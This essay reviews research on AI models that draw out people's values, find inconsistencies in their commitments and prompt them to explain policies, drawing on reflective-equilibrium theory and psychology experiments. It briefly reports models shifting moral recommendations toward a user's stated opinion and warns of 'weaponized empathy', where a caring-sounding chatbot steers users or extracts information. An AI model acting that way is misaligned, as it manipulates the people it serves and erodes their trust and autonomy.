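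Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people the model had questioned with the share among those who had only written a paragraph. The two shares were generally close, which suggests that the questions didn't cause a large shift in one direction. But the shares would also have matched if the questions had made some people stricter about theft and as many others more lenient.

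### Values inferred from small talk

A later study, *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), used casual chats instead of an interview. Twenty people in their twenties talked with "Day", a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions told it to talk like a good friend and did not mention values. Over about three and a half weeks, participants sent it an average of 159 messages each, about topics such as work, games and dinner plans. They also completed a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures 19 values, including tradition, achievement and care for nature, with three items each. A language model then answered the same 57 items on each person's behalf, using only their chats.

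On a six-point scale, the model gave the same answer as the person 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time, though two sets of random answers would come within one point of each other 44% of the time. After correction for chance, agreement was moderate for humility and achievement but close to zero for public image. The model also tended to overestimate people's independence and underestimate their attachment to tradition.

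Participants then compared two charts of their values without knowing where each came from. Fifteen chose the chart based on their own questionnaire answers as the better representation, and five chose the model's. Some of the five had reason to doubt their questionnaire answers. One had misread several items, and another said that Koreans like her always pick something in the middle. The questionnaire is therefore an imperfect standard.

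Many of the model's errors came from assuming that people didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. One man rated his concern for his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up. It also gave a low score for wealth to someone who had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. Several participants pointed out that Day knew only part of them, and one compared herself to the moon, because people see only one side of it.

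Seventeen of the 20 participants worried about companies using this technology to build value profiles, although most said they had not felt uneasy seeing their own chats analysed. One said that Day had seemed like a person but had been taking notes in the background. The chats also revealed information about people who had never agreed to take part, such as one participant's roommate and another's mother. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot's replies sound caring but serve to steer the user or extract information. They also worry that a profile made during exams or a bad month could become the user's lasting idea of who they are.

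### Comparisons with human interviewers

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first direct comparison of the data that human and AI interviewers collect. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained but non-expert human or a small language model. The topic was seeking help with academic work. In about the same time, the model asked more than twice as many questions and drew out roughly 65% more text.

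Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale. Guven and colleagues found no difference between the groups, but the sample was too small to rule out a gap of up to three-quarters of a point. The coders gave identical scores only 53% of the time, though their scores were within one point of each other 94% of the time. Only students talking to the model skipped questions. On the first day, the model repeated questions and once produced long irrelevant passages, so Guven and colleagues discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system. The study supports using models to gather more material, but it did not test whether a human and a model would reach the same account of someone's values.

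Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated their AI interviewer as polite, clear, motivating and impartial, with somewhat lower marks for compassion. Such ratings are useful to designers because people who feel judged may stop answering. But the ratings support claims about comfort and clarity, not about the accuracy or depth of the answers, as *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) cautions about its own questionnaire.

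A retest would be more informative. If the daughter repeated the interview three weeks later, and nothing had changed at home, she ought to get a similar card. Neither Klingefjord and colleagues nor Yun and colleagues report repeating the process with the same people. Yun and colleagues report only that, within one sitting, the model's answers to the three items for each value were about as consistent with one another as people's own answers were. Even a good retest result could mislead, because a model that fits everyone's answers into the same few phrases would also produce stable cards.

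### Finding values or making them

Retesting assumes that the person had a definite value to begin with, which research on preferences gives some reason to doubt. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair gave a high chance of a small prize, and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

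They thought this happened because choosing between bets draws attention to the odds, while naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. If people had been consulting an existing preference, they should have ranked the bets the same way in both cases. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind.

People can have values before anyone asks about them. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected people to construct their preferences mainly when a choice is unfamiliar or requires a trade-off between things they want. The daughter loved her father long before she opened the app, but she may never have had to weigh a promise against the risk of a third fall. Her answer might depend on whether the model first asked about the promise or the fall. It might also depend on which story she remembered, since the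 story supplies most of what goes on the card.

Some participants in *AI and My Values* revised their view of themselves after reading the model's reasons for its scores. The man with the low score for national security said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, but the model's only evidence was that he hadn't mentioned the subject to a chatbot. A woman who had rated herself highly on caring for nature also got a low score. She still said she cared a lot, but admitted she wasn't doing much about it. Her case looks more like a discovery, because she could check the score against her own behavior.

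Helping someone form a new value can be acceptable. Socrates' questions in the *Theaetetus* were supposed to help people work out what they believed, and the daughter could reason her way to a view she didn't have before. But a card might present this new view as something she had believed all along, which would give her less reason to question it or to notice how much of the wording came from the model.

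Her approval would show that she had read the description and accepted it, but not whether the model had found the value or helped to make it. Reading the description would also give her a chance to catch obvious mistakes. Apart from accuracy, approval matters because people should have a say in any account of their values that a company plans to use. But she might approve a card because it is flattering, because it is better worded than anything she would have come up with, or because she is tired of objecting, as the Christian participant may have been by the third time the model asked. And approving one card doesn't mean she would have rejected a different one.

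Yun and colleagues avoided part of this problem in another test. They had a model answer questions in each participant's voice, and participants rated how much each answer sounded like them without knowing what it was based on. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers based on their chats averaged 77 and answers based on their questionnaire 73. Answers based on the opposite of their views averaged 35, but those based on random values still averaged 51. Some participants gave the random answers middling ratings because they were nice, or general enough to fit any kind of value. The answers based on chats clearly did better, but pleasant answers written without any knowledge of the participant would have got a good part of the same score.

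The values-card study had no comparison of this kind. Klingefjord and colleagues could have mixed each person's card with several that other people had approved for the same question, then counted how often participants picked their own. A harder test would check whether people act on the values on their cards. If the daughter attends to the moments when her father wants company, she will sometimes stay for supper when she had planned to leave, and her father could confirm whether she does.

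## Finding inconsistencies and working toward reflective equilibrium

Once an assistant has drawn out a person's commitments, it can compare them and ask about any that conflict. People use "inconsistent" to mean several different things, and each needs a different question.

### Four kinds of conflict

A logical contradiction is a set of statements that can't all be true. The daughter deciding about the care home contradicted herself in her claims about her father's safety, his right to take risks and his clear mind. Contradictions like hers usually appear only when someone works out what the statements imply together. She has to give up at least one of her claims, and an assistant can fairly tell her so.

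Whether a principle conflicts with a person's judgment about a case depends on how strictly they meant the principle. Someone who says that lying is wrong and then approves of a lie to a dying woman has contradicted themselves only if they meant that lying is always wrong. Most people mean something looser. The assistant should ask whether they allow exceptions before it asks them to choose between the principle and their judgment about the case.

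People can also treat like cases differently without stating any principle. The man with the dangerous neighbour had once reported a drunk forklift driver, yet he hesitated to report the neighbour, an old man who could no longer see well enough to drive. His two judgements conflict only if the cases are alike in every way that matters. He might reply that the forklift driver chose to drink, while his neighbour didn't choose to lose his sight. So it is useful to ask him what difference he sees. If he can't name one, that is some evidence that one of the judgements is wrong, but people often notice a difference before they can describe it.

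In a conflict of values, there may be nothing to correct. The daughter cares about her father's safety and about his freedom to live as he likes, and no arrangement will fully provide both. She has to decide what to do, but she doesn't have to stop valuing either. Jonker and colleagues point out that values may be incommensurable, meaning no common scale ranks them.

A woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home may find that her values conflict. An assistant that mistakes this conflict for a contradiction will imply that one of her values is an error. If she believes the assistant, she might conclude that her father's freedom never mattered much. That would make the decision easier, but it would also remove her reason to make up for the freedom he loses. She might not think of keeping his house for six months in case he hates the home, or of driving him back to his old pub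 on Fridays.

Researchers can also mistake a difference in wording for a contradiction. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions in language models' moral answers by translating them into formal logic. In one scenario, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. In answer to one version of the question, a language model said that the right choice depended on motives and consequences. In answer to another, it said that the choice depended on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother, while considering the long term. Nokhiz and colleagues counted the answers as conflicting because the two descriptions are not equivalent. But a thoughtful person could give both answers, since they describe the same difficult weighing in different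 words.

### A formal model of the adjustments

Descriptions of reflective equilibrium usually leave open whether to revise the principle or the judgement when the two conflict. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the process into rules a computer can follow. Their model starts with a fixed pool of sentences about a topic, the negation of each sentence, and a list of which sentences imply which.

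The commitments, *C*, are the sentences that the person accepts. They can be about particular cases or quite general. They can't include a sentence and its own negation, but they may contain less obvious contradictions. The theory, *T*, is a set of principles from the same pool, and it must be fully consistent. *C*₀ stands for the commitments the person starts with. A single score measures how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

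*Z* = α · *A*(*C*, *T*) + β · *S*(*T*) + γ · *F*(*C* | *C*₀)

*A* is account, or how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. *S* is systematicity, which is high when a few principles imply a lot. *F* is faithfulness, or how much of the starting point is kept. The weights α, β and γ set how much each counts and add up to 1.

To calculate account, the computer gives the theory a penalty of 1 for each commitment that it contradicts or fails to imply, and a penalty of 0.3 for each implication that the person hasn't accepted. It divides the total by the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations, then squares the result and subtracts it from 1. Because of the squaring, large misfits lower the score disproportionately more than small ones. Faithfulness works the same way, with a penalty of 1 for each starting commitment that the person has dropped or denied and no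 penalty for new ones. For systematicity, the computer takes the number of principles minus one, divides by the number of sentences the theory implies, squares the result and subtracts it from 1, so any theory with a single principle gets the maximum score of 1.

The computer holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score, then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest score. It repeats these steps, breaking ties at random, until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues call the result a full reflective equilibrium if no other combination scores higher and the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else.

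Suppose, for example, that the daughter's pool has five sentences. The first is a freedom principle, that clear-minded adults may take whatever risks they like with their own lives. The second is a safety principle, that a family must keep a frail parent out of danger, whatever the parent wants. The other three are that her father may refuse the heart operation, that he may walk to the shops alone, and that he may stay in his house. The freedom principle implies all three, and the safety principle implies the negation of each.

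She starts with three commitments: her father may refuse the operation, he may walk to the shops, and he may not stay in the house. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, as in Beisbart and colleagues' examples.

The computer first looks for a theory. The freedom principle contradicts her judgement about the house, for a penalty of 1. It also commits her to two sentences she hasn't accepted yet, the principle itself and the denial of the safety principle, for 0.3 each. The total is 1.6. Divided by 5 and squared, this comes to 0.102, so account is 0.898. Systematicity is 1 because there is only one principle, and faithfulness is 1 because she hasn't changed any commitments yet. The score is:

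0.35 × 0.898 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.964

No other theory does as well. The safety principle contradicts two of her judgements and scores 0.905. A theory that just lists her three judgements as separate principles scores 0.907.

The computer then holds the freedom principle fixed and revises her commitments. If she accepts everything the principle implies, she has to reverse her judgement about the house. Account rises to 1, faithfulness falls to 0.96, and the score is 0.996. If she adopted the principle but kept her judgement about the house, the score would be 0.986. So she changes her mind and accepts that her father may stay. After that, neither step changes anything, and she has reached a full reflective equilibrium.

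### Changing the starting point or the weights

Now suppose she has a brother. He agrees with her at the start that their father has the right to refuse the operation but has to move out of the house. Unlike her, he thinks their father shouldn't walk to the shops alone. With the same weights, the safety principle fits his judgements best, and he ends up accepting everything it implies, including that their father had no right to refuse the operation. The siblings began by agreeing on two judgements out of three. They now disagree about all three, and each has a score of 0.996.

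The weights matter as much as the starting point. Suppose the daughter keeps her original judgements, but account now has a weight of 0.8 and systematicity only 0.1. The list of three separate judgements scores 0.972 and the freedom principle scores 0.918, so she keeps all three judgements, rejects both principles and stops at 0.984. The freedom principle and the reversed judgement would together have scored 0.996, but she can't reach them because she would have to change her theory and her commitments at the same time, and each step changes only one.

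She can also end up with a contradiction. If the weights are 0.4 for faithfulness, 0.4 for systematicity and 0.2 for account, she adopts the freedom principle but still insists that her father can't stay in his house. The process stops there because reversing that judgement would lose more in faithfulness than it would gain in account.

Beisbart and colleagues use this dependence to answer an old complaint, made by Richard Brandt among others, that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. In the formal model, how conservative it is depends on the weight given to faithfulness. They leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether the weights should vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose them. An assistant in conversation has no explicit weights, but its questions can have a similar effect. Repeatedly asking the daughter for one principle that covers all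 three cases favours systematicity, while repeatedly reminding her of what she said at the start favours faithfulness.

Beisbart and colleagues also ran simulations on a pool of seven sentences. From 500 random starting points, the process reached a highest-scoring state 95% of the time, and three-quarters of those states were full reflective equilibria. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. These are good results for a small problem. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, later tested the original model and three variants under a much wider range of conditions. They found the results depended heavily on the weights and the number of sentences, and declined to draw a general conclusion about how well the variants perform.

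The calculation also soon becomes unmanageable. A person can accept, deny or take no position on each sentence, so five sentences allow 243 sets of commitments and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. Beisbart and colleagues concede that nobody reconsiders everything at once, and suggest that a more realistic version might change one commitment at a time.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) presents a formal model that more closely resembles a conversation. Ten simulated people consider cases one by one. Each person's principle consists of a central example and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition about a case clashes with the principle, the person can suppress the intuition, come back to the case later, choose a new central example or change the limit.

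Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed their simulation so that each of ten people would reach an equilibrium, but all ten reached the same one only in very limited conditions. The simulated people had to share a great deal, such as their starting principle, their intuitions, the order of the cases and their way of handling clashes. Even two people who start out identical can reach different equilibria if one drops an intuition where the other amends the principle. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities agree largely because their members influence one another, which the simulated people couldn't do.

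Users who go through the same steps with an assistant therefore shouldn't be expected to reach the same conclusion. If they do, it would be worth checking whether they started with similar views or whether the assistant led them there.

### How people respond to a conflict

Simulated people always revise something when the score tells them to. Experiments with real people give a more mixed picture.

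Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied people who endorsed a principle of saving as many lives as possible. After considering a single dilemma in which nearly everyone rejects the action that would save the most lives, participants endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change lasted for several hours.

Decisions about particular cases seem harder to change. Stanley and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*, had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma, then showed them reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both. Opposing reasons changed more decisions than supporting ones, but the difference was small, and most people kept their first decision whatever they read. Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice as better.

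The two results are compatible. Horne and colleagues measured belief in an abstract principle, which may be easy to weaken, while Stanley and colleagues measured a choice that people had just made. If this difference holds in general, a real daughter would probably keep her judgement about the house and decide that the freedom principle has exceptions. The formal model, with its usual weights, kept the principle and reversed the judgement. A designer who wants to help people reconsider a decision can't assume that pointing out a conflict will be enough. Convictions that people refuse to trade may be even harder to shift with a counterexample.

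Showing people two cases side by side is another way to expose a conflict. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren et al., 2018) used two well-known dilemmas. In one, a person can divert a runaway trolley so it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people who consider the dilemmas separately approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing. People who considered them together judged them more consistently.

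An assistant can easily do the same thing, for example by putting the forklift driver and the neighbour in one question. But greater consistency is an improvement only if the cases really are alike. Many philosophers think it is worse to use someone's body to stop a trolley than to redirect a trolley that then hits someone, so they have a reason to answer the two dilemmas differently. A person who shares this view but can't put it into words might give it up just because the cases look similar.

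### Whether language models can do the checking

An assistant that looks for conflicts in a user's commitments should be able to tell a change in substance from a change in wording. Recent tests of language models' own moral verdicts give some reason to doubt that models can do this.

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated conversations with GPT-5.4-pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini models. A simulated user described a dilemma, gave one reason for acting and one against, and asked what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models tested, also rated every answer on a scale from "definitely do not do it" to "definitely do it". Swapping the order of the two reasons flipped the recommendation between acting and not acting in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Giving the reasons in two messages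 instead of one changed the recommendation in 10% to 24% of cases. When the reasons came in separate messages, all four models leaned toward whichever came last.

The language models did better in other ways. Small talk about the weather didn't change their recommendations, and they generally responded to relevant new facts. When the user stated an opinion early on, the GPT and Gemini models moved toward it by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average, while Claude did not shift significantly. Tennant and colleagues used only one random seed for each language model, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the reversals.

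van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did measure that variation. They gave four older language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Asked the same thing three times, the language models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of the posts. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%.

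The format of the request also affected the verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed 22.5%. Language models that write out long reasoning before answering were only slightly more consistent, changing about 19% of their verdicts when the format changed.

In one post, a man wrote that his girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. She asked him to make her a cup of Earl Grey, and he asked if she was sure, which upset her. Three of the four language models said that nobody was at fault. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question about whether he had been wrong with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four switched to blaming him, although only his tone had changed. An assistant this sensitive to tone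 might notice a conflict in a confident user's commitments but miss the same conflict in a hesitant user's.

Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of up to 78%, but the highest rate comes from only nine pairs of answers about the woman with dementia, seven of which they counted as contradictory. Averaged over all four of their scenarios, the rate was 25% when the question appealed to duties and 22% when it appealed to consequences. All three language models were small. The questions were also too different for the comparison, since one asked whether it was morally correct to lie to the mother and another asked whether it was morally correct to tell her the truth.

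None of these studies tested whether language models can find conflicts in what someone else has said. That task may be easier than judging a dilemma, because whether three sentences can all be true has a definite answer that an ordinary logic program can work out. But the user's remarks must first be made precise enough to compare. When the daughter said that nobody may overrule a clear-minded adult, she could have meant a rule without exceptions or only a claim about one operation. A language model has to decide which she meant, and the order and tone of her remarks could sway its decision.

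Researchers could test whether a language model can distinguish contradictions from hard choices. They could write conversations in which some speakers contradict themselves and others only face a hard choice between two things they value, then count how many contradictions the model finds and how many hard choices it wrongly reports as contradictions. Until someone has done this, an assistant should present a possible conflict as a question and quote the user's own words, so that she can say if she meant something else.

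### Giving up the better commitment

A person can become consistent by giving up the commitment that was right, which is a serious objection even to an assistant that detects inconsistencies perfectly. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. He believes that this is stealing from Jim's owner and that stealing is wrong, but he can't bring himself to turn in his friend. An assistant would correctly find a conflict between his principle and his feelings about the case. Huck has heard the principle from every adult he knows and has only his affection for Jim to set against it. If the assistant pressed him to be consistent, he might well hand Jim over.

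The formal model does not prevent this. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls during the process, which they call progress. But the score measures only fit, simplicity and closeness to the starting point, and a set of beliefs that defends slavery could do well on all three. In the worked example, the daughter's judgement about the house was dropped because it was outnumbered two to one. She may have had better grounds for it than for the other two, since she had twice found her father on the floor.

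Beisbart and colleagues say that it would be easy to let some commitments count for more than others. This would help the daughter if she were surest of her judgement about the house, but not Huck, who is quite sure that stealing is wrong and thinks his sympathy for Jim is a weakness. Wide reflective equilibrium could help him more, but someone has to supply the arguments against slavery, and an assistant that only compares his commitments with one another won't.

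The objection is strongest against an assistant that treats consistency as the goal, and weaker against one that only points out conflicts, because Huck could also have used the conflict to question the principle. Philosophers disagree about how much consistency matters, so an assistant should let a user leave a conflict unresolved. Huck does this in the novel. He never works out that slavery is wrong, and he helps Jim believing that doing so makes him wicked.

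For each possible change, an assistant can also ask what else the person would have to accept. The brother might be content with the safety principle until he hears that it would have let the family force the heart operation on their father. If he finds that intolerable, he has learned something about the principle that he wouldn't have noticed by thinking only about the house.

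## Asking people to explain how their preferred policy would work

A person's commitments can be consistent and still depend on an unexamined belief about cause and effect. Suppose the man with the dangerous neighbour now supports a law that would make drivers over 80 pass a road test every year. He thinks the law would save lives, and nothing else he believes conflicts with it. An assistant that only looked for contradictions would have nothing left to ask. With an explanation prompt, the assistant would ask him to say, step by step, how the law would lead to fewer deaths. Ideally, he will find he knows less about this than he thought and hold his view less rigidly.

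### The illusion of explanatory depth

The idea comes from experiments on how well people understand household objects, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they then wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They then answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

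People judged their knowledge of other things more accurately, including capital cities, film plots and how to bake cookies. *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues* (Yılmaz, 2021) gives several reasons why people overestimate their understanding of how things work. Someone looking at a device may think they know more about it than they do because they can see its parts. Knowing that brakes stop a car can feel like knowing how brakes work. People also rarely have to explain anything fully, because listeners seldom ask follow-up questions. When the psychologist Rebecca Lawson gave people drawings of a bicycle with parts such as the chain missing, almost half couldn't fill in the parts correctly, and expert cyclists did no better.

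### From zippers to taxes

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, applied the procedure to politics. They recruited 198 Americans online and asked about six policies: unilateral sanctions on Iran, a higher retirement age for Social Security, single-payer health care, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, a national flat tax, and merit pay for teachers. Participants rated their understanding of all six, then explained how two of them worked. Supporters and opponents of a policy got the same task. The average rating of understanding for the explained policies fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

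The more important question was whether their opinions changed too. Participants gave their position on each policy from 1, strongly against, to 7, strongly in favour. Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as the distance from the midpoint:

extremity = |position − 4|

Extremity therefore runs from 0 to 3, and both a 1 and a 7 score 3. Someone who moves from 6 to 5 has become more moderate, but someone who moves from 6 to 2 has changed sides and is just as extreme as before.

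Among the 87 people who gave their positions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28, as if about one answer in eight had moved one point towards the middle. Some of them might have softened their answers because they felt they ought to after writing a poor explanation. The other 111 participants therefore gave their positions only after explaining, and their average was 1.19, also lower than the first group's starting average.

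Fernbach and colleagues think that explaining made people uncertain, which made them more moderate. Participants who were less certain at the end held much less extreme positions (a correlation of −0.75), but they rated both at the same point in the experiment, so the correlation can't show which came first. The link between extremity and the fall in understanding was much weaker (−0.19).

### Mechanisms and reasons

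Fernbach and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether any careful thought about a policy would have the same effect. Some people explained how a policy works, and others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. If the man says that nobody who can't read a house number should be driving, he has given a reason for the law but hasn't explained how an annual test would get such people off the road. A reason can appeal to a rule, a value or a feeling, and people can often give one without knowing much about the policy. Chatbots that ask users for arguments supporting their view, like some tested at Stanford, are asking for reasons.

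Fernbach and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check, which left 47 participants asked to explain mechanisms and 65 asked to list reasons. Positions became more moderate among those who explained mechanisms and didn't change among those asked for reasons. The difference between these changes was at the conventional threshold for statistical significance, so it was weak evidence that the two tasks affect positions differently. Rated understanding also fell a little among people asked for reasons, mainly because some couldn't think of any.

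A third experiment measured behaviour. Of the 92 people included in the analysis, 45 explained how either cap-and-trade or the flat tax would work, and 47 gave reasons for their view of one of these policies. Each then received a bonus of 20 cents, a fifth of their pay for taking part. They could keep it, turn it down, or donate it to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among people who started with the strongest views, those who explained were less likely to donate than those who gave reasons. There was no significant difference among people who started with the weakest views. The experiment had no group that did neither task, so it can't show whether explaining discouraged donations or giving reasons encouraged them.

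### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. Their samples were roughly three to four times as large as the originals, and they registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

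Participants again rated their understanding lower after explaining. But their positions became no more moderate, and explaining had no effect on how much they favoured their own political side. Crawford and Ruscio did confirm an older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. This makes it more plausible that listing reasons raised donations in the original experiment. It also means that a chatbot that asks "why do you think that?" may strengthen the opinion it is supposed to help the user examine.

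Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found the opposite of the original effect. People who described their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions on it. The study involved 5,139 people in Hong Kong after a period of political conflict there, and used more controversial policies than the original research.

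Yılmaz ran two studies with Turkish students, 241 in the first and 250 in the second. In the first, students' ratings of their own understanding of moral issues, such as a ban on abortion, fell by 0.58 points after they explained the issues and by 0.06 after they gave reasons. The average extremity of their views on these issues was 1.98 both before and after explaining. On non-moral issues, such as daylight saving time, it fell from 1.23 to 1.13, but this change was not reliably different from that in the group that gave reasons. In the second study, explaining hardly changed extremity on either kind of issue.

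Accounts differ on whether the original finding has replicated. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records two attempts, by Crawford and Ruscio and by Walker and colleagues, both as failures. The philosopher Levy (2023), in *Too humble for words*, says that researchers have replicated the finding several times and cites three other papers. Even so, the large replications that failed should count for more than the original study, which found a small effect in small groups. A designer can expect an explanation prompt to lower people's ratings of their own understanding, but shouldn't expect it to moderate their politics.

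### Consequences and protected values

Steven Sloman, one of the original researchers, thinks the effect is real but limited to certain issues. He and Marc-Lluís Vives argued in 2022 that explaining how a policy works should matter only to people who support it for its consequences. Others support a policy because it expresses a protected value or marks them as loyal members of their party. Levy, for example, wouldn't expect Republicans to drop an abortion ban soon if research showed that it led to more abortions, or Democrats to abandon affirmative action quickly if it turned out to reduce the hiring of under-represented groups.

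Sloman and Vives compared four policies. They expected people to judge two of them, cancelling student debt and capping the price of prescription medicines, by their results. They expected protected values to govern views on the other two, stricter background checks for gun buyers and tougher conditions for US citizenship. Explaining how a policy would work reduced both people's ratings of their own understanding and the extremity of their views, but only for student debt and medicine prices.

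Sloman and Vives also suggested that Crawford and Ruscio didn't find the effect with the original policies because views on those policies might have become matters of party identity in the eight years between the two sets of experiments. This is possible, but they proposed it after the failure, and one could easily say the same about any policy that didn't produce the effect. Yılmaz's results don't fit this explanation well, because students' views on the non-moral issues should have moved and didn't clearly do so. The results aren't a decisive test, though, since a person can hold a moral view entirely because of its consequences.

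Sloman's earlier results were also mixed. Yılmaz could not find a written report of a study that Sloman had mentioned in a book, and asked Sloman about it. Sloman described three studies. In the first, explaining lowered understanding and made views less extreme only for issues that people judge by consequences. In the second, understanding fell only for issues based on values. In the third, people became more extreme on the issues they judged by consequences. A better test would ask each person, before they explain a policy, how much their support depends on what it achieves. The same policy could then be classed as consequence-based for one person and values-based for another.

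An assistant could also ask this. The man might say he would drop the road-test law if it saved no lives. He would then have a reason to work out whether it would save any. His sister might oppose the law because she thinks singling people out by age is demeaning. She could explain fully how the test would prevent crashes and still have no reason to change her mind.

### How a chatbot would ask

The assistant should first establish which policy and which result the person has in mind, then ask how the policy would cause that result, step by step. The wording of the question matters because people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, a person asked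 "How does the law work?" might describe who has to book a test and when. The question "What would happen first, and what would that cause?" is harder to misunderstand.

Suppose the man replies that old people take the test, the bad drivers lose their licences, and there are fewer crashes. A language model can break this into steps and look for one he hasn't explained, which here might be how losing a licence leads someone to stop driving. The assistant asks what would keep someone who had failed the test off the road. "The police," he writes. It asks how the police would know. He thinks of his neighbour, who lives two miles from the nearest shop, and admits that the old man would probably drive there anyway. The assistant could then ask how he would change the law to address that, or whether he would still support it as it stands.

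A chatbot could have an advantage over a questionnaire because it could notice when someone gives a reason instead of a mechanism and ask again. In Yılmaz's two studies, 90 of the 232 students told to explain mechanisms didn't do so for any of their four issues. But the evidence doesn't show that better compliance would revive the original effect. When Yılmaz excluded the students who hadn't complied in the first study, a significant difference in extremity between the two conditions appeared, but it was on the moral issues, where Yılmaz had predicted none.

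Asking again also depends on whether the model can tell a good explanation from a bad one. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, used ChatGPT to assess people's written explanations. Ratings of understanding fell further among people who had overestimated how well they would explain something, which is some evidence that the model's assessments reflected real differences in quality. But judging a finished explanation of a familiar object is easier than finding the weak step in a half-stated argument about a law. A model that wrongly reported a gap could make someone doubt a sound explanation.

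### Confidence, moderation and understanding

These three outcomes are different, though easy to confuse. If the man rates his understanding lower after the conversation, he has lost confidence in his knowledge, but he may support the law as strongly as before. If he moves from "strongly in favour" to "somewhat in favour", he has become more moderate, perhaps without learning anything about road safety.

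Lower confidence is the best-supported result. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (Humiston, 2023) replicated it with a much larger sample than earlier studies. But the loss of confidence may not be specific to the policy. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found that explaining one phenomenon also made people less confident that they understood an unrelated one. A man who had just failed to explain a zipper might therefore feel less sure about road tests too, even if he had found no flaw in his reasoning about the law.

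People who become less confident in their understanding sometimes also moderate their views. In *Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times*, people whose ratings of how well they understood covid-19 symptoms fell the most also tended to moderate their views on restrictions the most. This correlation doesn't show that one change caused the other, and Crawford and Ruscio's participants lost confidence without becoming more moderate.

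Doubt also doesn't necessarily make people more open to argument. Humiston expected a persuasive message about a policy to have more effect on people who had first tried to explain the policy, but it had less. An assistant that asked someone to explain a policy to prepare them for the opposing case might therefore make that case less effective.

Levy argues that moderating a view can also be a mistake. Very few people could explain how a vaccine works, let alone how manufacturers produce and ship it. The rest are still justified in supporting vaccination because they rely on people who do understand these things. When they find they can't explain it, they should reconsider what their belief is based on, but they needn't hold it less confidently. His argument is weaker in fields where, as he accepts, experts are not much more reliable than anyone else. When someone can't explain any further,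 an assistant could ask whose judgement they are relying on and why they trust it.

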